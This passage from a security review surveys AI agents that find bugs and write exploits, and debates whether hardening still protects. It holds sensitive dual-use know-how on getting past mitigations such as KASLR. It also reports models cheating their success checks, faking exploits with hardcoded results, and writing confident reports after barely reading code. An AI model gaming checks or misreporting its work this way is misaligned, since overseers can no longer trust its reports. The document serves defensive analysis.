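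Even the corrected definitions were often wrong. KLEE reported 1,345 errors, and fewer than a third caused a crash when replayed in the real code. A driver can put a program into a state it would never reach by itself, and the errors the solver finds from that state may be impossible in practice. The replay catches many such cases but not necessarily all, because it also calls an internal function directly with data the driver has prepared. A confirmed crash therefore doesn't always mean that an outsider could cause it.

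SAILOR found nothing in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, although it used 37 per cent of its tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill by) on them. Functions in these projects work only after several set-up steps, such as opening a database, and the model could not reproduce those steps within its 60 turns.

### Combining models with solvers

In 2024, *Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation* used a language model to write queries for the SMT solver Z3. By 2026 several groups had arrived at the same division of labour, which Granberry and colleagues sum up as "the LLM proposes, the solver checks, concrete execution confirms".

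One system uses AI agents and CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool, to look for bugs in Python web applications. Symbolic execution had rarely worked on this kind of software because the code does not specify what each function should do, which leaves a solver nothing to check it against, and because the code depends on a database, which a solver cannot run. An agent therefore writes a short contract for each function and a simplified model of the database. CrossHair then searches for inputs that break a contract, and other agents judge the results and write a test for each apparent bug.

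The researchers applied the system to 5,406 functions from 11 popular applications. CrossHair alone could run 4.5 per cent of them. It could run 29.5 per cent with the ordinary start-up code that a developer would write once per project, and 81 per cent with the agent's simplified model of the database. CrossHair found a violation in 2,113 functions, but only 241 of these were real bugs, according to the audit. Most of the others came from the model returning something the real database never would, or from similar mismatches.

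For comparison, the researchers asked the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, to read the same files and look for bugs without any solver. It found more:

| | Bugs that a test reproduced |
|---|---|
| Model reading the code, no solver | 1,824 |
| Combined system, total | 1,050 |
| Combined system, noticed by the agent while writing contracts | 829 |
| Combined system, found by CrossHair | 221 |

The combined system also cost more, at least $2,821 against about $1,640, but it found 312 bugs that the plain reading missed. Of these, 45 were missed by every reader, including the agent that wrote the contracts. Nearly all of the 45 involved odd inputs that look harmless. In a similar bug elsewhere in the results, an application checks that a piece of text consists of digits, then converts it to a number. Python counts a superscript 2 as a digit but can't convert it, so the request crashes. A person or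 a model reading the code easily misses this case, whereas a solver tries any input the check allows.

These are ordinary bugs, most of them minor, and the researchers did not try to exploit them. The study suggests which part of the work each tool does well. It also shows that nothing in the system catches the error when the agent writes a contract that is too weak, because CrossHair finds no violation and the bug goes unnoticed. A contract that is too strict does make CrossHair report a violation, which the audit can trace to the contract.

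SAILOR's comparison with a plain agent had the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.6, with full access to each project and no limit on turns, confirmed only 12 flaws, while SAILOR confirmed 379. But SAILOR started from a long list of specific places to examine, and the plain agent had to choose where to look. Without that list, SAILOR confirmed 31 flaws, so most of its lead probably came from the list. Granberry and colleagues, by contrast, sent four agents through every file, each looking for a different kind of mistake. A plain agent's score depends heavily on how thoroughly it is made to search.

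*Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (Nong and Cai, 2026) describes PoVGen, a system that produces inputs that trigger a known flaw. One model locates the place where the flaw takes effect, a search finds paths leading there, a second model writes down the conditions along each path, and a third proposes an input that meets them. If the third model fails, PoVGen uses an SMT solver instead. Nong and Cai trained the last two models to imitate a conventional symbolic execution engine and solver, using paths, formulas and solutions that those tools had produced.

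On a benchmark of 490 known flaws, PoVGen triggered 79 per cent when given the patch, compared with at most 50 per cent for fuzzing and under 3 per cent for conventional symbolic execution. Nong and Cai also tested it on 250 published flaws with no public triggering input, and it triggered about 75 per cent, or 65 per cent without the patch. In their survey of 7,474 published flaws in open-source projects, 73 per cent had a patch but only 17 per cent had a public triggering input. The lack of a public input now gives less protection against attacks on N-days. Defenders can also use triggering inputs to test patches, and Nong and Cai found six patches that did not fully work. A triggering input typically only crashes the program, however, and PoVGen does not attempt the later steps of an exploit.

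Some exploit-writing agents do not use a solver. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) presents VulnSage, which describes in plain language the conditions an input must meet and has models reason about them. It produced about 35 per cent more exploits than the best earlier system. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes HPTSA, in which a planning agent sends out specialist agents. On 14 real zero-days, HPTSA did 4.3 times as well as agents working alone. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that the finalists' systems in that contest, the successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, combined models with fuzzers, and that few used solver-based fuzzing. An agent can check an exploit by running the program, and it can write its own solver query when it meets difficult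 arithmetic.

### Heelan's experiment

Heelan's earlier systems had automated single stages of exploit writing. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), he described giving the whole job to agents. The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter with a zero-day flaw that Heelan had found using an agent. No exploit for the flaw existed, so the models could not have memorised one.

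Heelan built one agent on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and another on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He set six scenarios with different mitigations, goals and rules. The goals included starting a command line, writing a file and connecting back to a server that the attacker controls. Some rules made the exploits more realistic. For example, the agents might have to assume that they did not know the heap's starting layout, or avoid hardcoding memory offsets. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens a run, which came to about $30 with Opus 4.5. *AI and Security*, an account of the experiment by the German technology outlet heise online, stresses that the agents received no hints, only an environment for trying things out.

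The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits and solved most scenarios in under an hour. Both first worked out how to use the flaw to read and change the interpreter's memory at will. They did this by reading the source code, using a debugger and trying different approaches. Heelan's earlier system, Gollum, had left this work to people.

GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan describes giving the hardest scenario to GPT-5.2, so Opus 4.5 may not have attempted that one.

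In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write specified text to a specified file. The defences included address randomisation, non-executable memory, fine-grained control-flow integrity on the interpreter, a hardware shadow stack and a measure that makes certain tables of addresses read-only. A sandbox stopped the interpreter from starting a shell, and Heelan had removed all its functions for reaching files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 succeeded after a little over three hours and 50 million tokens, at a cost of about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was nearer $150. The method was new to him and he could not find it described anywhere, though he suspected that professional exploit writers knew it.

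Heelan gives two caveats. QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so success on it suggests but does not demonstrate that models will be able to exploit browsers. The agents also used known weaknesses in the mitigations and gaps in how people deploy them, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not break any mitigation in a new and general way. The way they combined these into a chain for this flaw was new.

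Later work has weakened the caveat about browsers. In *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron describes spending a week steering Anthropic's Opus through an attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Pedhapati says this took many sessions and a lot of patience, and that the target contained a version of Chrome nine releases out of date. Three months later, *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had, with "limited nudges", written a full exploit for a recent Chrome's renderer, the part of the browser that processes web pages. Both are single demonstrations by a company that sells security testing, and an attack on a Chrome user would normally also need a way out of the sandbox around the renderer. They nevertheless suggest that the size and complexity of a browser engine delayed agents by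 months.

An agent that has read about a mitigation's known gaps can look for one of them in each new target, but more capable models will not necessarily break the mitigation itself.

### What automation needs

Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's output is limited by the number of tokens it can spend rather than the number of skilled people it employs. He expects exploit writing to reach that point and advises preparing for it. His main evidence is that, as the scenarios got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models' ability. The experiment covered one flaw in one program, with ten runs per agent in the standard set-up, so it shows that extra spending helped but not how far the pattern continues.

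Heelan says a task can be industrialised in this sense only if an agent can search for a solution without human help. The agent needs an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to react sensibly to what it finds, so that using more tokens covers more of the possibilities. A weaker model would use the extra tokens to repeat its mistakes. Heelan judged that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were good enough on QuickJS, but left open whether they would be on a full browser engine.

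The agent also needs an accurate, fast and automatic way to check its solutions. Exploits suit this kind of checking unusually well because a working exploit does something that should be impossible. In normal use, QuickJS cannot open a network connection or start another program. In one scenario, Heelan's checking program therefore ran the interpreter and waited for a connection, which would show that the exploit had worked.

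A careless check can count failed exploits as successes. heise online mentions that Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat. *PoC-Gym* (2026) tested models on 20 known flaws in Java software and found that they often produced exploits that looked valid when run but were not. Some simulated the flaw instead of triggering it, and others had the expected result written into them. Checking whether the run had passed through the vulnerable code exposed many of these. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) addresses the same problem by combining symbolic analysis with test runs and a comparison of how different versions of a program behave.

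*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that is harder to fool. A small fixed program first sets a challenge. To test whether an exploit can read private files, for instance, it generates a long random secret and puts it in a file that the attacker should not be able to read. It accepts the exploit only if the agent returns the secret, so a confident description is not enough. The researchers write that with a check like this, "proof generation becomes a search problem". Their system scanned 50 widely used projects and listed 17,574 possible flaws. Agents wrote tests that triggered 1,212 of them, and 510 exploits passed the challenge.

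People still had to review the challenges and the test machines, because an exploit can succeed against a badly configured copy of a program and fail against a real installation. But they reviewed each set-up only once and could then reuse it for many flaws. A failed challenge shows only that the attempt did not work.

According to Heelan, how far automation can spread depends partly on whether the agent can search offline. An exploit writer can install a copy of the target, crash it thousands of times and send nothing to the victim until the exploit works. Noisy failures then lose much of their protective value, because the crashes happen on the attacker's own machine. Secrets that change from machine to machine still protect the victim, because the finished exploit must discover the victim's memory layout when it runs. Heelan's rules against fixed offsets and a known heap made his agents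 write exploits that relied less on knowing that layout in advance.

Other parts of an intrusion do not allow this kind of rehearsal. An intruder moving through a company's network, keeping access to it or copying data out has to search in the real environment, where a single wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says his experiment provides less information about these tasks. He suggests watching for automation of the work of engineers who keep large online services running, as an early sign that these intrusion tasks are being automated. The engineers also explore a live system in which some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, are final. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had completely automated their work.

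## Three views on whether hardening can stay sound

AI agents now do much of the tedious work of writing exploits, so defences that relied on attackers running out of patience should protect less than they used to. Security engineers disagree about how much less, and about what to do instead. Researchers at Anthropic and some academics expect defences that only make attacks tedious to lose much of their value. Engineers who maintain browsers and operating systems reply that layered defences still stop most attacks. Advocates of memory-safe languages and formal proof think software will stay secure only if its makers remove whole classes of flaws or prove that none are left.

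Much of this argument dates from the months after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners so that defenders could prepare.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) work with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous the company's models could be. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they distinguish two kinds of mitigation. Some protect mainly through friction, meaning that an attacker can get past them but only through many tedious steps. Others are hard barriers, which deny the attacker a fact or an ability that extra work alone does not supply. Models running at large scale "grind through these tedious steps quickly", so Carlini and colleagues think friction may protect considerably less against attackers who use them. They say that hard barriers such as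 KASLR and W^X remain important.

Suppose the makers of the library kiosk keep visitors' names and staff records in separate areas of memory, and breaking that separation takes a long, odd sequence of searches and cancelled requests. An attacker can buy an identical kiosk and try sequences until one works, and that sequence will also work in the library. If a specialist needs three weeks to find it and an AI agent needs one night, the separation has lost most of its value. Now suppose each kiosk also picks a random memory address for its code when it starts. The attacker can't learn the library kiosk's address by testing the identical one, however long they spend. They need information from the library's kiosk itself, which they could get through a flaw that makes it print part of its memory.

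The argument that friction will fail is based on how routine exploit writing is. Carlini and colleagues call it "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining well-understood primitives. Most human exploit writers don't invent new techniques either, so a model that only recombines old ones can still match them. Ptacek adds that a model has learned every documented kind of flaw before anyone shows it a target, and that elite researchers' attention now costs almost nothing. This makes it practical to search code that experts used to skip. The model found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that people had overlooked for 17 years, and Carlini and colleagues think it can search even the files a person would skip because they assumed somebody had already checked them.

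Attackers also need less skill than they used to. When *Phrack* printed instructions for buffer overflows in 1996, readers still had to carry them out themselves. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Heelan's forecast that token budgets will replace headcount as the limit on attackers supports the same view. An agency with fifty exploit writers would struggle to hire another fifty, but it could double its token spending in an afternoon. Heelan admits that this may not happen, but thinks it is better to prepare needlessly than to be caught unprepared.

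Mathias Payer, who co-wrote *Eternal War in Memory*, takes the economic argument further in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*. He predicts that agents will destroy the market for exploits by turning them into a cheap commodity. Vendors use prices in that market to show how well they protect people. Apple, for example, estimates that spyware chains cost millions of dollars. If Payer is right, vendors will lose this way of measuring their defences as well as some of the protection.

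Payer calls tedious mitigations useless, while Carlini and colleagues say only that they "may become considerably weaker". The second claim is easier to defend but hard to test. The passage that separates hard barriers from friction gives two examples of hard barriers but none of mitigations that only add friction, so anyone testing the prediction must first decide which defences it covers.

### The trouble with KASLR

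KASLR is an awkward example of a hard barrier because Carlini and colleagues report elsewhere in the same post that the model bypassed it. The model built nearly a dozen working exploits for the Linux kernel by chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws. In their example, it used one flaw to bypass KASLR and others to gain control. It also found a case in which the kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs one of its addresses, which defeats KASLR without any memory error.

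All of these attacks started from a program already running on the machine. The model also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth.

These results are compatible because extra work helps an attacker get past KASLR only if it finds an address leak. An attacker with twenty flaws that write to memory and none that leaks an address has no exploit, and further work on those twenty will not produce one. A single leak may make all twenty usable, and models have made searching for leaks much easier. KASLR is therefore a hard barrier for someone with one flaw, and much closer to friction for someone who can keep finding more. Its strength depends on how many leaks remain and how many the attacker can reach.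 A local program can make the kernel do many things that a remote attacker cannot, which probably explains part of the gap between the local and remote results.

The Linux kernel documentation describes defences that rest on a secret as "statistical", which seems more accurate than "hard barrier". W^X does not depend on a secret, so it is closer to a hard barrier. But code reuse does not violate W^X, so an attack can succeed even when W^X is enforced.

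### Layers that each demand another flaw

Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun point out in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that one flaw is seldom enough to take over a modern browser. An attacker who exploits the JavaScript compiler controls only a sandboxed process dedicated to one site, and defenders can block the rest of the attack by fixing any one of the flaws it needs.

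The engineers' strongest evidence is an attack that stopped working. In recent years, outside researchers had sent Mozilla several ways of escaping the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze these templates by default in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each case separately. When the engineers later read the logs of AI models searching Firefox for flaws, they saw many attempts to use this route, which the frozen templates had blocked. They describe this as a "direct payoff from previous hardening work" and say it pleased them more than finding more bugs.

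The logs show that one design change blocked one route for the models Mozilla was running, but the same scans found several other ways out of the sandbox. Mozilla decides what to repair without relying on its layers of defense. It rates memory errors as serious based on how the program crashes, and assumes that someone could exploit any of them with enough effort.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar judgement from a much broader test, in which agents attacked ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. They conclude that standard mitigations "remain effective barriers" because these eliminated most of the agents' exploits, but that current mitigations alone are probably not enough. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Anthropic worked on both this study and the post about friction. The two positions are compatible, since a defence can stop most exploits today and still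 owe much of that success to requiring work that is becoming easier for attackers.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, bases its argument on the conditions in which its customers run software. Writing for Red Hat in April 2026, Gunnar Hellekson, Subhro Kar and Keith Grant discuss five possible Linux kernel flaws that an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude Code. The company's security team provisionally rated two as low severity and two as moderate, and judged the fifth a stability bug with no security consequence. The three writers say that address randomisation and SELinux, a set of rules limiting what each program may access, often make vulnerable code hard to exploit in practice.

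In its own case notes, Red Hat gives more weight to whether attackers can reach a flaw than to defenses such as SELinux and KASLR. SELinux does not apply to the first flaw because that code runs inside the kernel. Red Hat rated the flaw low mainly because the affected service is not open to the internet by default. Another flaw requires the attacker to log in first, and the stability bug depends on a feature that Red Hat does not ship. KASLR appears in only one of the five assessments. The company has an obvious interest in reassuring customers, and rating flaws one at a time can miss what each would add to a chain of exploits. But Red Hat is right that attackers cannot use a flaw they cannot reach.

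People who defend layering often say that layers multiply the attacker's difficulty, which is true when the attacker must pass every layer in a single try. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers and an attempt on any one of them succeeds one time in ten. A single try at all three succeeds one time in a thousand. But if the attacker can practise each layer on a copy and keep every success, the tries add instead of multiplying, and the attacker needs about ten for each layer, or thirty in all. Layers keep their full effect when they depend on something the attacker can only learn from the victim's machine, and a layer with no usable flaw stops the attack however many tries the attacker makes.

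Niels Provos, who has run security at the payments company Stripe, gives an example of a layer that attackers could not practise against. According to Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, which summarises an interview, his team had restricted Stripe's servers to contacting a few approved internet addresses. In late 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in log4j, a widely used Java library, that let attackers make a server download and run their code. Security teams elsewhere worked through the weekend, but Stripe's servers could not fetch the code, so Provos took a three-day weekend off and his team patched on its own schedule.

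Provos calls such a rule a security invariant, a guarantee that the infrastructure enforces without anyone having to judge each case. The rule left the flaw in place, so it was hardening, but it removed an ability the attack needed. It would not have hindered an attacker who could do the damage without downloading anything.

### Removing the flaws, or proving them absent

In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome's security team calls mitigations a "critical first line of defense" because most of Chrome is still C++. The team is extending them, for example with a type of pointer designed to neutralise many attacks on freed memory. But it expects mitigations that work while a program runs to bring diminishing returns within the next few years.

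The reason is that a check on every memory access slows a program whenever it runs, whereas a compiler can check a rule once, before anyone installs the program. Chrome's engineers also follow the Rule of Two, under which no piece of code should combine untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. C++ code that reads web pages must therefore run in a sandbox however many mitigations it has, and sandboxes also slow the browser. A component written in Rust can do the same job with high privileges and no sandbox. The team plans to use Rust first in parts of the browser with a long record of flaws, such as the code that reads images and fonts.

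David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, is more impatient. In August 2026 he gave a keynote called "The End of Rare" at the Black Hat security conference. In an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026), he described the reasoning that he thinks AI has overturned: "We said we're safe because this is rare and it costs a lot." Microsoft had explained its mitigations in much the same terms in 2011. Weston does not think faster patching is the answer, because it still leaves attackers time to exploit a flaw and they need to succeed only once. He wants companies to use their engineers' productivity gains from AI to rebuild software in memory-safe languages and mathematically prove properties of it.

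Gaynor, a security engineer, describes doing something similar on a small scale in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. Gaynor helped a team with an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines. It built database commands by pasting in whatever the user had typed, so a user could type a command of their own. Its pages also displayed users' text in a way that let the text run as code. These two mistakes, repeated throughout the program, accounted for more than 90 per cent of its flaws. The team wrote one function that handled users' text safely and moved every database command to it, often by automated search and replace, instead of reviewing each command. An automatic check then rejected any new code that accessed the database another way. Within a week or two the team had fixed thousands of flaws, and the check kept them from coming back.

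A mitigation leaves a mistake in the code but makes it harder to exploit. Gaynor's method makes the mistake impossible to write, as memory-safe languages do for buffer overflows. Gaynor thinks the main reason to look for flaws in finished code is to learn which kinds of mistake a project's tools still permit. Repairing each flaw and moving on wastes most of that information.

Gaynor suggests that teams with too many reports to find time for large technical changes accept slower repairs to individual flaws for a while, and divide the larger project into pieces that each bring some benefit. Gaynor concedes that not every flaw can be fixed this way. Of the ten leading causes of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025, Gaynor counts six that can be, including the top three.

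Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit that supports rewriting critical software in memory-safe languages, expects the move to Rust to continue even if AI can clean up old code. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove most of their existing flaws, perhaps as many as 95 per cent, by the end of 2026. But many projects lack the money and staff, and any later change to the code, including a fix, can add new flaws. Aas also thinks models write better code in languages with stricter rules and will make it much easier to convert old C and C++.

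Formal verification requires more than using a memory-safe language, which rules out only certain mistakes. The developer must prove mathematically that a program does what a written specification says. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes as the first with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. It is a microkernel, so it does very little itself and keeps programs apart from one another, including most of the services that a larger kernel would contain. A small kernel gives attackers less code to attack, but Heiser notes that researchers have found critical flaws in commercial microkernels too. seL4 differs from those in having a proof, and Heiser calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

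Proofs of this kind have taken experts a great deal of time. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the formal verification company Galois hopes that AI will change that. It points to AI systems that have solved problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős and turned human proofs into a form that a computer can check. It expects models to take over much of the labour that people have done by hand, as with the statement about the limit in the Sendmail loop, and imagines a correctness proof becoming "the last patch you need". Galois has a commercial interest in the idea and concedes that today's tools are fragmented and hard to use. In spring 2026 it had a plan but had not yet shown the result, and its first proposed step was to build tests that measure how good AI-written proofs of software are.

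Academic and policy groups support the same approach. In NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue that restrictions on AI models and automated patching cannot by themselves counter attacks that cost less than a dollar. They recommend building software from the start with memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026), published before Mythos Preview appeared, proposes a task force to bring formal methods to the companies whose failure would do the most damage to the country. For companies that cannot adopt these methods immediately, it suggests memory-safe languages as a first step.

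### What they agree on

None of these people recommends dropping hardening. Carlini and colleagues want to keep hard barriers and re-examine the rest. Cappos and Johnson want software built differently from the start, but their list includes sandboxing, which is a mitigation. Chrome's team is adding mitigations while it moves code to Rust. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic and contributed to its post on friction, evidently sees no conflict between the two arguments.

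They also agree that patching is not enough on its own, though almost all of them want it to go faster. Carlini and colleagues advise software makers to release security fixes sooner and users to install them automatically where they can. Weston, Gaynor and Galois object to relying on patching alone, because a team that only repairs what it finds will always be responding to the last discovery.

### Where they part

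Payer thinks the effort an attack takes no longer protects software much. The security consultancy TrustedSec takes a more mixed position in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, a post named after a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls. It expects most attempts to keep failing, but says retrying is becoming so cheap that "failure matters a lot less". The post gives no measurements. How much a failure matters also depends on whether it happens on the attacker's own copy of the software or on a live network.

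They also disagree about how reassuring it is that defences still stop most exploits. If a mitigation defeats nine exploits out of ten, a browser maker can reasonably call it a success, since attackers must now find and develop many more flaws to get one that works. But it hasn't helped the owner of a machine that the tenth exploit reaches. Weston takes the owner's view in remarking that attackers need to be right only once, while Mozilla takes the browser maker's in its pride in its frozen prototypes.

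Another dispute is whether attackers break strong defences or go around them. Heelan's agents used known gaps in the mitigations and did not find a general way to defeat any mitigation. The FreeBSD exploit faced even weaker defences, because FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's address and its compiler settings had left the vulnerable function without a canary. TrustedSec describes most organisations' defences as a patchwork of exceptions, old systems and half-finished deployments. If attackers succeed mainly through such gaps, closing them would restore much of the protection, and defences designed to leave few gaps, such as Apple's always-on memory tagging, should work well. If models become able to defeat the mitigations themselves, consistent deployment will help much less.

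Advocates of safer construction differ about how much it can guarantee. Galois writes of proving that flaws cannot exist, Heiser states the assumptions behind his claim for seL4, and Gaynor hopes to make some kinds of flaw rare where they cannot be eliminated. Carlini and colleagues give a reason for caution, reporting that Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart, even though it was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in one of the marked sections where such languages let programmers handle memory directly, as code that controls hardware must. The model could not turn it into a working exploit.

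Finally, they differ over who gains more from AI. Payer says that agents currently favour attackers. Eric Rescorla, a veteran designer of internet security protocols, agrees in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) and thinks this may last for some time. Carlini and colleagues expect a rough transition and then an advantage for defenders, who can use models to fix flaws before releasing new code. Chrome's team says that defenders already have the advantage and that it intends to keep things that way. Provos thinks the alarm over newly discovered flaws is misplaced, because companies already had more flaws than they could manage and lacked the incentive to fix the underlying problem.

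In May 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that he expected a more dangerous short term, partly because many systems never receive patches and partly because finding and exploiting a flaw seemed easier than finding and fixing one. He expected defenders to eventually have the advantage. By September, software makers were releasing patches in unprecedented numbers, and Schneier (2026) called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He also warned that attackers can use AI to work out an exploit from a patch as soon as it is published, so the benefit goes to those who install it immediately.

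## Does a defence that only costs effort still protect?

Cheap AI labour weakens a defence much more if attackers can practise breaking it offline, on a copy of the program, than if they have to guess on the victim's own machine, where a failure may alert somebody.

### Three weeks of work and a tag with 16 values

Suppose a mitigation contains no secret but makes exploits so awkward to write that a specialist needs three extra weeks, which costs $15,000. It deters attackers who expect to earn less than that. If an AI agent can do the same work in runs that cost $1,000 each, and one run in three succeeds, an exploit costs $3,000 on average. The attacker also no longer has to find a specialist and can start thirty runs on the same evening. The mitigation still deters anyone who expects to earn less than $3,000, but the finished exploit works on every copy of the program, so an attacker with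 1,000 victims pays only $3 for each.

The cost of finding a flaw should include failed runs, which published figures often leave out. Carlini and colleagues say that the run in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, and the full set of about a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings.

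A memory tag with 16 possible values works differently, because an attacker who guesses blindly causes 15 crashes on average before succeeding. If the exploit must pass two independent checks in one attempt, it succeeds once in 256 tries on average, and the attacker needs 178 tries for better than even odds. These odds are the same for a beginner and an expert, and for a model run costing $10 or $10,000. More analysis helps only if it finds a leak that reveals the tag or a way to do the damage that avoids the check.

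The figure of 256 applies when the tags change after each crash and the attacker wants one particular victim. If the tags stay the same and the attacker can tell which check failed, they can work out one tag and then the other, in about 16 tries on average. Someone willing to attack anybody could make one guess on each of 10,000 phones and get into about 625 with one check in place, or about 39 with two. Thousands of phones would crash, so the manufacturer would have a good chance of noticing.

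Offline work can also reduce the number of live attempts an attacker needs. In the FreeBSD attack described by Carlini and colleagues, the server rejected any request that lacked a particular value, which had about four billion possibilities. At ten guesses a second, an attacker would need almost seven years on average. The model found that the server gave any caller enough information to narrow the value to a few guesses. The limit on guessing had depended on nobody making that connection, which takes only careful reading.

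### Weeks of expert time, hours of model time

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that expert penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, said would have taken them weeks. The testers' figure is an estimate, not a measured time. IAPS, a policy think tank, similarly puts the usual human time for a sophisticated exploit at days or weeks in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

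The clearest measurement comes from a Firefox test that Anthropic described in March 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in the browser and asked it to exploit them. An exploit counted as a success only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Anthropic concluded that finding such flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them.

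A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts. IAPS estimates that it costs about five times as much to run as its predecessor. If it used as many tokens, the whole test would have cost about $20,000, or roughly $110 per exploit, down from $2,000 per exploit with the earlier model.

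According to a footnote in the April post, the models attacked a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or its other layered defences. Anthropic said that Firefox's full set of defences would have stopped the two March exploits. Elsewhere in the April post, Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits they discuss ran on fully hardened systems, but this does not apply to the Firefox figures. The model's 181 successes also involved fewer than 181 different flaws. The test used 50 categories of crash, according to hugobowne, whose website summarises Anthropic's test report, so many of the successes were probably repeats.

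The comparison is still useful because the flaws and the test program stayed the same while the model changed. In March, anyone measuring how hard these flaws were to exploit would have found a success rate of about one per cent at best. By April, the same measurement would have looked alarming. Testing an effort-based defence against today's model therefore doesn't show how it will perform against later ones.

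Mythos Preview did much worse without a promising flaw to start from. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It took full control of ten fully patched programs, which earlier models had never done in this test, but at nearly all the other entry points it caused at most a crash.

### A kernel check with exceptions

Carlini and colleagues also describe a case in which a mitigation blocked the model's direct route. A flaw let an ordinary program read kernel memory one byte at a time. But the Linux kernel checks the data it copies out to programs. It refuses to copy most kinds of internal record, including those that would have helped the model most, and stops any program that asks for one.

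However, the check lets some other kinds of memory through. Mythos Preview worked out which ones and found enough information there to defeat KASLR and continue the attack. It then used a second, unrelated flaw to gain full control of the machine. All this took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The check never allowed a forbidden copy, but the model still reached its goal because the permitted memory contained enough of what it needed. The check had only made the route longer. If that memory had held nothing useful, more searching there would not have helped. A strict rule can work as friction or as a hard barrier, depending on what it still permits.

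The case is limited evidence. Both flaws had been patched for more than a year, and the exploit needed a permission that most hardened machines do not grant. Carlini and colleagues chose it as one of the two best examples from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. In a few tests on known kernel flaws, they noticed the model referring to published explanations of how to exploit them. They doubt that this accounts for the results, because the model wrote similarly complex exploits for unpublished flaws.

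### Hidden source code and obfuscation

Many companies keep their source code secret and ship only the compiled program. Some also obfuscate, or disguise, the code to hinder reverse engineering, which means working out what the program does. Regano, Canavese and colleagues write that obfuscation cannot in theory stop an attacker who has the program, but in practice delays attackers very effectively. It is therefore an effort-based defence almost by definition, and it succeeds if the reward stops being worth the effort or if a new version comes out and the attacker has to start again.

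Keeping source code secret now seems to provide little protection against the strongest models. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then gave it both the reconstruction and the original program and asked it to find flaws. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some in phone firmware that gave the researchers full control of the device. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the model wrote 8 working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox, whose source is public, and 8 from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source is not. The programs differ too much for an exact comparison, and the patches showed the model where to look, but it could write exploits without the source code.

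In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analysed, and scored each analysis out of seven for how much of the program it explained. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, did about as well as the ten best people. These three models took about 11 minutes for each program, whereas the people took 75 minutes for one and 47 for the other. The other six models were much less reliable, and some wrote confident reports after barely looking at the code.

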